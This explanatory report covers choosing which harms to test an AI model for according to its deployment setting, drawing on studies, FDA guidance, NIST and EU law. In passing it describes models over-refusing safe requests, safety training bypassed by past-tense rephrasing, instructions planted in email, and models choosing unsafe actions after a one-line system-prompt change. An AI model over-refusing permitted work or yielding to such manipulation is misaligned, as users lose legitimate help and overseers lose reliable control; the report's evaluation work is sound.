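# Choosing which harms to test an AI model for, given where it will be used

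## What choosing harms to evaluate involves

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model, or a product built on one, could cause or contribute to a given harm. Nobody can test for every harm, so a team has to choose, and a sensible choice depends on where people will use the model. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team at GovTech Singapore, the Singapore government's technology agency, gives two examples. A manufacturer of aerospace parts may not worry about hateful content, but wrong technical answers could put safety and quality at serious risk. The operator of a companion chatbot on social media may tolerate occasional factual errors, but hateful content is unacceptable because it could harm users emotionally.

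Both products could use the same model. The manufacturer would learn almost nothing useful from a score for hateful content, and the chatbot's operator would learn little more from a score for engineering accuracy. These examples are simplified, though, and further detail can change which harms matter. For example, a companion chatbot might misstate the safe dose of a painkiller, a factual error that no operator should tolerate.

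### Models and applications

A model is a trained network, a program usually learned from data that takes in text or other input and produces output. An application is the product people use, which contains the model. Much of the literature calls the application an "AI system". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces European Union wording that makes the same distinction, in which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components.

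An application's builder typically writes standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), connects it to a store of documents, and puts filters, or guardrails, on its inputs and outputs. Any of these can change the answer that reaches the user, so Goh and colleagues test the whole application from the outside, sending questions as a user would and reading the answers.

The application also determines what counts as a failure. In one of their examples, the owner of a customer-service chatbot that handles refunds may want it to avoid any conversation about self-harm, for fear of liability. The owner would then count even a safe and sympathetic reply as a failure, although a general filter for unsafe text would pass it. Silence may not be safer for the person typing, however. Refusing or deflecting a request that deserved an answer is called over-refusal, and it can also do harm.

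A model's setting of use consists of the circumstances that influence its effects: who uses it, for what, with which tools, data and safeguards, and whom the results affect. Many writers call this the deployment context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the deployment environment.

### Harm and risk

A harm is an actual injury or loss to a person, group, organisation or society. A risk is a possible harm, considered together with how likely and how severe it is. Bengio and colleagues define risk in almost the same way, as do safety engineers, whose vocabulary *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to advanced AI. Engineers also call a potential source of harm a hazard. If an assistant gives a technician the wrong torque for a bolt, and the part fails and injures someone, the wrong figure is the hazard and the injury is the harm.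 The risk combines the chance of such an injury with how bad it would be.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University breaks an AI harm into four parts: an AI system, an affected person or thing, the damage, and a link between the system's behaviour and the damage. Without that link, the damage is not an AI harm. For example, a child might run up a bill by dialling an expensive number at random on a phone that happens to contain an AI assistant, but the assistant's behaviour did not cause the bill.

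An AI system can harm people who don't use it. CSET cites the Dutch tax authority's system for detecting welfare fraud, which wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. The families lost their payments, and many fell into debt. Because the system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, it flagged immigrant families disproportionately. The system's users were tax officials, so a list that covered only harms to users would have missed all of these harms.

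CSET also sorts harms by how firmly the evidence establishes them. Some have occurred, as when a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Probable harms come from a known weakness in a system already in use, with identifiable people exposed to it. Implied harms are inferred indirectly from research. In a 2020 study, for example, researchers trained an X-ray-reading model on widely used data and found that it under-diagnosed some groups of patients, but they did not examine any system in clinical use. Speculative harms, such as an AI system launching nuclear weapons by accident, depend on systems or conditions that do not exist. In the stricter vocabulary above, only the first kind are harms and the rest are risks. The grading is still useful, because a team can discuss a candidate harm more productively when it knows what kind of evidence supports it.

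### What a test can measure

Some tests measure what a model can do, usually called its capability, and others measure what it tends to do, called its propensity. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats the two as separate properties. For example, one model may be able to write a convincing scam letter but nearly always decline, while another may comply every time but write it badly.

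*Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), guidance issued in November by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. This covers whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. The definition treats tests of specific capabilities as separate. Some requests seek something harmful, such as instructions for self-harm. Others are well-meant, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, but a bad answer could cause harm. For both, the guidance reduces the test to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Evaluators can't answer it without a description of the setting, because a response that is right for a nurse on a ward may be wrong for an anonymous teenager.

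Other evaluators use the term more widely. In an explainer, CSET counts probes for dangerous knowledge as safety evaluations. There is good reason to measure both a model's dangerous capabilities and its compliance with harmful requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from both before and after they add safeguards, since most had reported only one. Its case study found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had high dangerous capabilities and high compliance with harmful requests. That model is now old, but the reasoning still applies to its successors because a dangerous skill matters more in a model that will readily use it for anyone who asks.

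Both kinds of test measure the harm only indirectly. An evaluator who worries that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon must first choose an outcome to test for, such as the model supplying technically sound protocols. The evaluator then needs something countable, such as a score on biology questions or the time people take to draw up a plan with and without the model. CSET calls such measures proxies, and each step takes the evaluator further from the harm itself. For example, Batalis (2026) explains in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to spot errors added to published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help a user troubleshoot a failed experiment.

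### Why a choice is unavoidable

People can type anything into a chatbot. Goh and colleagues describe an "almost infinite space of input prompts" (prompts are what users send to the model) and conclude that theoretical guarantees of safety are impossible. Small changes in wording can matter. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

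A team can write far more test prompts than it has the time and money to evaluate. Suppose it wants to cover 20 harms for five groups of users in three languages, with 100 prompts for each combination. That makes 30,000 replies. At two minutes each, an expert would need 1,000 hours to read them, roughly half a working year, and would have to start again when the developer updated the model. This scale is realistic. For a pilot with two chatbots and three broad categories of harm, GovTech's team assembled 1,600 basic prompts and derived another 33,600 from them with templates for adversarial attacks.

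Automation eases this limit but does not remove it. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which calls deciding what to test "a non-trivial exercise", reports on a pilot that matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI, in banking, healthcare and other industries, with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants found that human grading alone would not scale, that grading by language models needed careful design and calibration against human judgement, and that experts remained critical at every stage. Ready-made test sets seldom suited the applications, except for checking the content of those open to outside users, so teams mostly relied on data specific to their own use. Each harm added to a list therefore requires more prompts, more grading and more time from someone who knows the field.

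Attention is scarce as well. Whoever decides on a release can weigh a dozen results with some care, and hardly three hundred.

Evaluation scores reflect only the harms a team chose to test. When Anthropic describes a model as safer than its predecessor, it means, by its own account, that the model did better on a specific set of evaluations. A harm outside that set could get worse and the claim would still be true. Goh and colleagues also warn that a perfect score does not imply zero risk. They add that a poor score does not necessarily rule out release, because a measure outside the test, such as requiring users to log in, may deter the attacks that succeeded during testing.

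### Who chooses, and what each can see

The model's developer usually chooses first. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that, before a release, the company tests whether Claude follows the company's usage rules, which cover child safety, election integrity, cybersecurity and other areas. A developer knows what data went into training, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, while outsiders often know none of this.

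Developers know much less about how a model is actually used. One model can serve hospitals, banks and schools at once, and Bengio and colleagues note that this makes it hard for developers to track all the applications that depend on it. Many harms also fall on people who are neither customers nor users, such as someone whose face appears in a fabricated intimate image, and a company may have too little reason to look for these harms.

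A company that builds an application knows its users, its documents and its instructions to the model. It also knows whether a person checks the output before it takes effect, as happened in 12 of the 17 applications in the AI Verify pilot. It can test the finished product, including its filters, but it generally cannot inspect the training data or find out everything the developer discovered and fixed. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, therefore recommends that an organisation's place in the supply chain should help determine which evaluations it runs. Goh and colleagues worry that testing by builders could shift the burden away from the developers of the most advanced models, and they insist that it complements the developers' own testing. A builder does best to ask what the developer has already tested and to spend its own budget on the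 risks that its setting adds.

Outside evaluators have no product to defend, but they depend on what others show them. In October 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that they worked solely from the company's internal report and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, but reviewers who work only from a company's report can examine the harms it covers far more easily than they can notice one it leaves out.

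Access has since begun to widen. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that it has started giving a METR team employee-like access instead. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes such arrangements but cautions that they may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

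### The order of the work

Evaluators should know which decision the results will inform before they choose which harms to test for. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which focuses on cybersecurity, links the design of an evaluation to that decision and to threat modelling, which means working out how somebody could cause harm with a system. Anthropic's guidance says such decisions include whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards should go with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should address. A test is easy to drop if its result could not change any decision.

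The work starts with describing the setting. Safety engineers do this routinely, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* begins by scoping the system and its context and by identifying hazards. The aerospace manufacturer would want to write down who asks its assistant questions, which manuals the assistant draws on, and whether an engineer checks an answer before anyone cuts metal.

Next the team lists candidate harms, usually using a harm taxonomy, which is an ordered list of kinds of harm with definitions. Bengio and colleagues describe taxonomies as a possible starting point, and a team should treat them only as that, because their compilers had other products in mind. The team then has to look for harms missing from the taxonomies by talking to people who know the work and reading about past incidents. For example, a general taxonomy will include false information but is unlikely to include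 an answer that was correct for last year's revision of a part and is wrong for this year's.

By now the list of harms is too long to test in full, so the team ranks them using a rule that accounts for likelihood and severity. Starting with the highest-ranked harms, it writes a test plan that specifies for each one what kind of user is asking, what counts as a failing answer, how many prompts to use, and who or what will grade the replies. The plan comes after the ranking because a team that starts with the test sets it can download is apt to conclude that the most important harms are those that already have tests.

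The team then revises its list of harms. Bengio and colleagues present risk management as a repeating cycle, and Goh and colleagues recommend periodic testing and review after release. A new tool, a new version of the model, a new group of users or an incident at another company can add a harm to the list or remove one. If the manufacturer opens its assistant to the public on a website, for example, hateful content becomes another harm to test for.

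## Evidence that safety results depend on the setting of use

The aerospace manufacturer and the companion chatbot are hypothetical, but researchers have tested whether safety results depend on the setting of use. Some varied who received a model's answers while keeping the answers the same. Others asked the same questions each time but changed what a builder adds to the model, such as documents or standing instructions.

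### The same answer for different people

Advice to fast for a day may be harmless for a healthy adult but put someone who takes insulin in hospital. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences matter in advice on health and personal finance. They started from 2,700 Reddit posts, used language models to turn requests for advice into questions anyone might ask, and chose six questions for each of eight themes, such as managing debt or buying a home. They then put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025.

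The team then recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts, such as income and debts. A highly vulnerable client had several problems, for example a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The team kept three profiles at each vulnerability level for each theme.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. In one condition it graded for a generic user, and in the other it was given a profile and graded for that person. The answers were identical in both, so any difference in the grades came from the profile.

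When graded without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When graded for highly vulnerable people, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", across all three models and both subjects. For people of medium vulnerability, the score for health advice fell by about a point and the score for financial advice hardly changed. Scores for the least vulnerable people stayed level or rose slightly. An evaluator who grades answers without a user profile is therefore likely to miss harms to highly vulnerable people.

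The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Kempermann and colleagues used a single judge model, o3, and refined its instructions on a pilot set, but they did not validate its scores against ratings by doctors or financial advisers. A judge model given a profile of a sick, poor and isolated person might score any advice lower, including good advice. The slightly higher scores for the least vulnerable clients suggest that o3 did not lower scores merely because a profile was present, but only expert ratings could show whether 3 is the right score. Three invented clients per level are also too few to represent a population.

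Other research gives reasons to be careful with model judges. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that one judge rated harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions.

Judge models can also be too rigid when the definition of safety changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models with altered definitions of safety, including one that made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when the new definitions required them to change more than 15%. They adapted more than twice as well when the researchers removed the word "safety" and asked them to sort the same prompts into classes 1 and 2. The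 judges could evidently understand the definitions, but their training about what counts as unsafe interfered with applying them. A company that writes its own safety policy may therefore get grades that reflect a model developer's policy rather than its own.

Context also changed what human raters judged safe in *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe context for each of 450 requests that look harmful, and about 21 people rated every combination, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. The models tested often disagreed with the raters, and Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches in commercial models when the context was safe. This suggests over-refusal, which a test without context would score as good behaviour. Because the researchers wrote the contexts to be safe or unsafe, the experiment shows that context can change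 whether people judge a request safe, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

### What people tell a chatbot and what they do with the answer

In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would give safer advice if people described their circumstances. For each theme, they asked 100 regular users of language models which of the 14 facts they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. They then added one, three or five of these facts to each question and collected new answers.

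With the extra facts, scores for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to nearly 4 when the judge could see the full profile, but they were still about a point below the scores for a generic user. Whether users or professionals had ranked the facts made no significant difference. The two groups largely agreed, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. Users would apparently mention the right facts, but five facts leave out much about someone whose circumstances are complicated.

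This study relied on what people said they would disclose, which may differ from what they type. It also covered only the first message, whereas a real chatbot can ask questions or remember earlier conversations. Even so, the study suggests that adding a line of background to a test prompt is a poor substitute for telling the grader who the user is.

Real users bring further problems. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.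 Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They did worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. With a real illness, that mistake could lead someone who needed an ambulance to stay home.

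The transcripts show that information was lost both in what users told the chatbots and in what they took from the replies. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the chatbot needed. Across the whole trial, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested about two conditions, only a third of them correct, and users were poor at telling which. Wording also mattered. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, but one chatbot reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

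Tests without human participants did not reliably predict these failures. Bean and colleagues compared the trial results with the chatbots' scores on multiple-choice medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% in the trial. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants. Their scores only weakly predicted which courses of action real people got right, and did not predict how well people named the conditions.

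The percentages are weak evidence about a chatbot released in late 2026, because the trial took place in 2024 with models that are now old, and its participants acted out written cases instead of describing their own symptoms. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do better. A team that plans to offer medical advice to the public would have to test its model with members of the public. If doctors will enter complete case notes, a test with complete case notes is much closer to the real use.

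### Documents, instructions and further training

Builders often connect a model to a search system that finds relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually makes answers more accurate and up to date. One might naturally assume that a well-behaved model will remain so when the documents are harmless.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Retrieval markedly changed the behaviour of eight models, with large increases in unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The model gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 risk categories without retrieval and in all 16 with it. A developer who used the results without retrieval to decide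 which harms to test for would have dropped nine categories in which the model gave unsafe answers once retrieval was added.

Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase. Nearly 95% of the retrieved document sets were safe, yet Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when given a safe set. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit.

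A later experiment, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), separated the possible causes by asking five small open models harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain it, and with unrelated documents on subjects such as gardening. Every model was least safe when it was given the document containing the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, correctly answered 15.9% of the harmful questions without documents and 82.9% with that document.

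When the documents were merely on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they had been without documents, or safer, while Qwen became clearly less safe. Unrelated documents made every model safer, partly because the models replied that they could not find the information. Such refusals are weak evidence of safety, because they could stop once someone adds the missing document. The finding by An and colleagues that safe documents can lead to unsafe answers therefore holds for only some models, and a builder has to test the particular combination of model and documents.

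Neither experiment included the strongest current models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. In the earlier study, the unsafe answers of the best commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% when it was given safe documents. Retrieval may affect safety less in today's leading models than in small open ones, but many builders use the small ones because they are cheap.

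The system prompt, the builder's standing instructions, has a different effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Some prompts emphasised refusing dangerous requests, for example, and others emphasised answering directly. A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply be refusing more of everything. To separate the two, the researchers used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

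d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Its d′ is 2.56 and its c is 0. After the builder adds a stern instruction, it refuses 96% of unsafe requests and 21% of safe ones. Its d′ is still 2.56, but its c has fallen to −0.47. The model refuses more unsafe requests because it has become more cautious, while its ability to tell them from safe ones is unchanged.

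The experiment produced much the same pattern. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. Their ability to tell safe from unsafe requests, measured by d′, depended mostly on the model. With the other factors set aside, the choice of model accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in d′ and the kind of prompt for only 8%. More detailed instructions also made models more cautious without reliably improving this ability. A builder who changes the system prompt should therefore test for both over-refusal and harmful compliance, because reducing one may increase the other.

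Two features of the design limit this conclusion. The three most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each received only 28 to 30 requests in this part of the study. The researchers also decided in advance which requests counted as safe, regardless of who sent them, so they could not detect a prompt that helped a model respond differently to a nurse and a teenager making the same request.

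Instructions can have much larger effects when a model chooses actions instead of answering questions. *History Anchors* (2026) tested models on 100 scenarios, each with four possible actions. When the researchers added one sentence to the system prompt asking the model to stay consistent with earlier behaviour, several leading models chose an unsafe action in 91% to 98% of scenarios. However, the rate of unsafe choices for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose by only 14 percentage points. A builder who wants an agent to finish what it started might well add such a sentence without thinking of it as a safety decision.

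Some builders fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples such as transcripts from their own help desk. Goh and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. The experiment is too old to show how much fine-tuning would weaken a current model's safety training, but it gives builders a reason to repeat the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning, including tests for harms unrelated to the new examples.

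### What an average score conceals

Developers and testing companies often combine results for many harms into one score. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) shows how much this can hide about individual harms. Contreras tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025 against written policies in ten areas. He used 25 prompts for each area and discarded 24 of the 250 because the automatic grader had scored them inconsistently.

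The models gave safe answers 73.2% of the time on average, but the rate was 95.7% for misinformation, 53.8% for unqualified professional advice, and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest overall score, 86.2%, but scored 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. Command R had the lowest overall score, 52.4%, but scored 90.9% on misinformation.

The overall score is a weighted average in which each of the ten areas has a weight of one-tenth. Equal weights suit an application for which all ten areas matter equally, which is true of few applications. For example, a bank's assistant might handle customer records and answer questions about investments. If the bank gives half the weight to privacy and half to professional advice, the average for the same 20 models falls from 73% to 39%. The bank would also have little use for most of the other prompts, such as those on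 sexually explicit content or cruelty to animals.

The bank would still need to read the policies behind the scores. An answer failed the test for professional advice if it lacked a disclaimer, but the bank might care more about whether the advice was correct. The policy on impersonation prohibited content falsely attributed to real people, and Contreras notes that developers may regard some of that content as satire. A low score can therefore result from a strict policy or a weak model.

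The individual figures are rough. Only 22 privacy prompts remained after the discards, so the best model's score of 45.5% means it gave ten safe answers. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool, although a human rater agreed with the tool's grading on 93% of 226 sampled answers. The models have since been replaced, so their ranking is out of date, but any average can still hide a weak area.

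### Dangers that are the same everywhere

Some dangers hardly depend on the setting. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whether they come from a homework helper or a bank's assistant. Kempermann and colleagues distinguish harms that depend on a user's circumstances from universal risks, such as help with cyberattacks, and regard tests for universal risks as an essential foundation. CASE-Bench counts requests about crimes against children as unsafe in every context. Sun and colleagues took that rule from an earlier benchmark, so it reflects a moral judgement, not a finding from their raters. For similar reasons, developers test for certain dangers before they know how anyone will use a model.

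A developer's general safety results can help a builder choose between models. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the ability to recognise unsafe requests depends mostly on the model, and An and colleagues found that the models that were safest without retrieval were mostly the safest with it. But general results are not always a reliable guide. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe with documents that contained the answer or covered its topic.

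These studies cannot show what proportion of harms depends on the setting, because the researchers chose which harms to study. Kempermann and colleagues picked health and finance partly because safe advice in those fields depends on a person's circumstances. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left medical and legal advice out of their benchmark, partly because it depends so much on context.

Their benchmark included several dangers that most people would call universal. When the researchers supplied a document containing the answer, harmful responses tended to increase most in categories that included radiological weapons, chemical weapons and explosives. Such information may be about equally dangerous everywhere, but the chance that a model will provide it depends on the setting. Teams can therefore all need to test for the same harm, each in its own setting. For example, a company that connects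 a model to an archive of chemistry papers should repeat the developer's tests on chemical weapons with the archive connected.

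## Describing the setting of use

The first step in choosing harms is to write a record of the setting, usually a page or two long. A company can only know to repeat chemical-weapons tests with its archive of chemistry papers connected if somebody has written down that the archive is there. The record also shapes the tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to match real use as far as practical in the format of the prompts, the style of interaction and the difficulty of the tasks.

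### The fields of the record

Ten fields cover most of what a team needs to know about the setting. The examples below come from different imaginary products, and each shows how one fact can add a harm to the list and another can remove or weaken one.

| Field | A fact that adds a harm | A fact that removes or weakens one |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recruiters use the scores to reject applicants, so a wrong score can cost someone a job | The tool only finds free times for interviews, so it judges nobody |
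| Users | Anyone over 13 can sign up, so sexual content could reach children | Every user is a hospital pharmacist, who would notice an absurd dose |
| People affected who are not users | Landlords paste in references, so a false summary could cost a tenant a home | The input is machine readings, which contain nothing about any person |
| Subject matter | People ask about medicines, so a wrong answer could injure them | It covers only opening hours and parking, so a wrong answer wastes a trip |
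| Languages | A third of customers write in Tamil, in which nobody has tested the filters | Staff write only in English, the main language of the developer's tests |
| Actions without approval | It pays refunds by itself, so a fraudster could talk it into paying | It drafts refunds, and a clerk approves each one |
| Tools and data | It reads incoming email, so a stranger could plant instructions in a message | It can read a public price list and nothing else, so it has no secrets to leak |
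| Surrounding safeguards | The builder has switched off a filter to make replies faster | Users must log in with a staff account, which deters abuse |
| Number of uses | With a million conversations a month, a failure in one of every 100,000 happens about ten times | In a trial of 20,000 conversations, the same failure would probably not happen at all |
| How errors are caught | People wrongly refused a benefit rarely appeal, so nobody sees the mistake | Automatic checks reject faulty code before anyone runs it |

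Most facts in the right-hand column reduce a harm without removing it. A pharmacist will notice a dose a hundred times too large but may miss one that is double the correct amount. Some facts reduce one harm but create another. Staff accounts deter abuse, but they attach a name to every question, so a leak could reveal which employee asked about HIV treatment.

The purpose field should state what people do with the output, because that determines which errors matter. The International Network's guidance gives the example of a hiring tool, where one employer may want to avoid missing strong candidates (high recall) and another may want to filter out weak ones (high precision). Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are strong, and the tool picks 50 people, 45 of them strong. Its 90% precision may satisfy the second employer, but its recall is only 45%, so 55 strong applicants have lost their chance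 of an interview.

Entries should be specific enough for someone to check. "A nurse reviews every reply" could mean ten minutes on each of six replies or ten seconds on each of 400. Both take about an hour, but only the first is likely to catch a subtle mistake. If nobody knows a fact, the team should write "unknown" and keep any harm that depends on it on the list until someone finds out.

### Context of use at the US Food and Drug Administration

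How much testing a harm needs depends largely on what happens between the model's output and its effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea in some detail. In the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs, the equivalent of the setting is the "context of use". This is the specific role and scope of a model in answering a stated question. A company writes down the question and the context of use, then rates the "model risk" on two factors:

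- Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the decision, compared with other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how significant the result of a wrong decision would be.

In one of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours under observation as an inpatient. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home after their dose. The model's influence is high because its output alone would determine who goes home. The consequence of an error is also high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

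Drug B is an injection sold in vials. A model uses images of each vial to check that it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detailed evidence for high-risk models than for low-risk ones.

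The FDA rates decision consequence, meaning how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be, without considering how the company uses the model. Other teams would benefit from doing the same, because a second check on the model's output makes a harm less likely but usually no less severe.

The Drug B example may overstate what sampling can catch. Suppose the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a large batch. If 10% of the vials are underfilled, the sample will almost certainly include one. The chance falls to about 40% if 1% are underfilled, and to about 0.5% if one in 10,000 is. Sampling would therefore reveal a badly adjusted filling machine but would almost never find an occasional bad vial, which is a good reason to photograph every vial. A team should record both that a check exists and which errors it can catch.

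In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that applies similar reasoning to generative AI. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper uses two axes, how independently the device acts and how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A score for the risk of future heart trouble is less directive than an instruction to seek emergency care. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) puts prescribing medication at the fully autonomous end of the first axis.

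The FDA also asks whether patients face greater risks than health professionals because they are less able to judge an answer, and whether use by a generalist differs from use by a specialist. Listing only "clinicians" in the users field may therefore be too vague. For tools that decide how urgently someone needs care, the agency notes possible safety concerns with sending too many people to hospital as well as too few.

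The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would work only for errors that monitoring can detect. For example, if a chatbot wrongly tells someone to stay at home, the company may never learn what happened next.

Neither document is binding. The 2025 guidance is still a draft and applies to evidence about drugs, not to chatbots in general. The discussion paper does not change policy, and comments on it closed on 19 October 2026. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that the pace of the agency's AI work is uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer have left. Searches for later documents may need both terms, since the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

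### The Map function in the NIST framework

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the setting without tying it to one industry. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The map function establishes the context.

According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation carrying out the Map function documents the system's intended purposes, the types of users and what they expect, the relevant laws and norms, and where people will use the system. It also records the limits of the system's knowledge, how humans will oversee the output, and the risks of components bought from others. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each effect on individuals, groups and society. After this, it should know enough to make an initial decision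 about whether to go ahead. NIST's *Map*, a page of suggested actions, adds that the organisation should consider whether a method without AI would work better.

Measurement comes after the setting has been described, and starts with the most significant risks. NIST also wants organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. Without that record, someone reading the test results can rarely tell whether a team chose not to test for a harm or never thought of it.

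Map covers more of the setting than the FDA's context of use, but it lacks an equally clear rule for deciding how much testing to do. It is also voluntary, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggested actions as they like. People therefore learn little from a company's statement that it follows the framework unless they read the record the company produced.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still the published version, but in August 2026 NIST's website described it as under revision. In July 2025 the White House had instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The new version may therefore not prompt teams to consider misinformation, but a team building a news assistant would still need to test for it.

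### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes describing the setting a legal duty for some systems. The Act starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including the conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising help define this purpose. The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not be malicious, as when a tired doctor pastes a child's details into a tool designed for adults.

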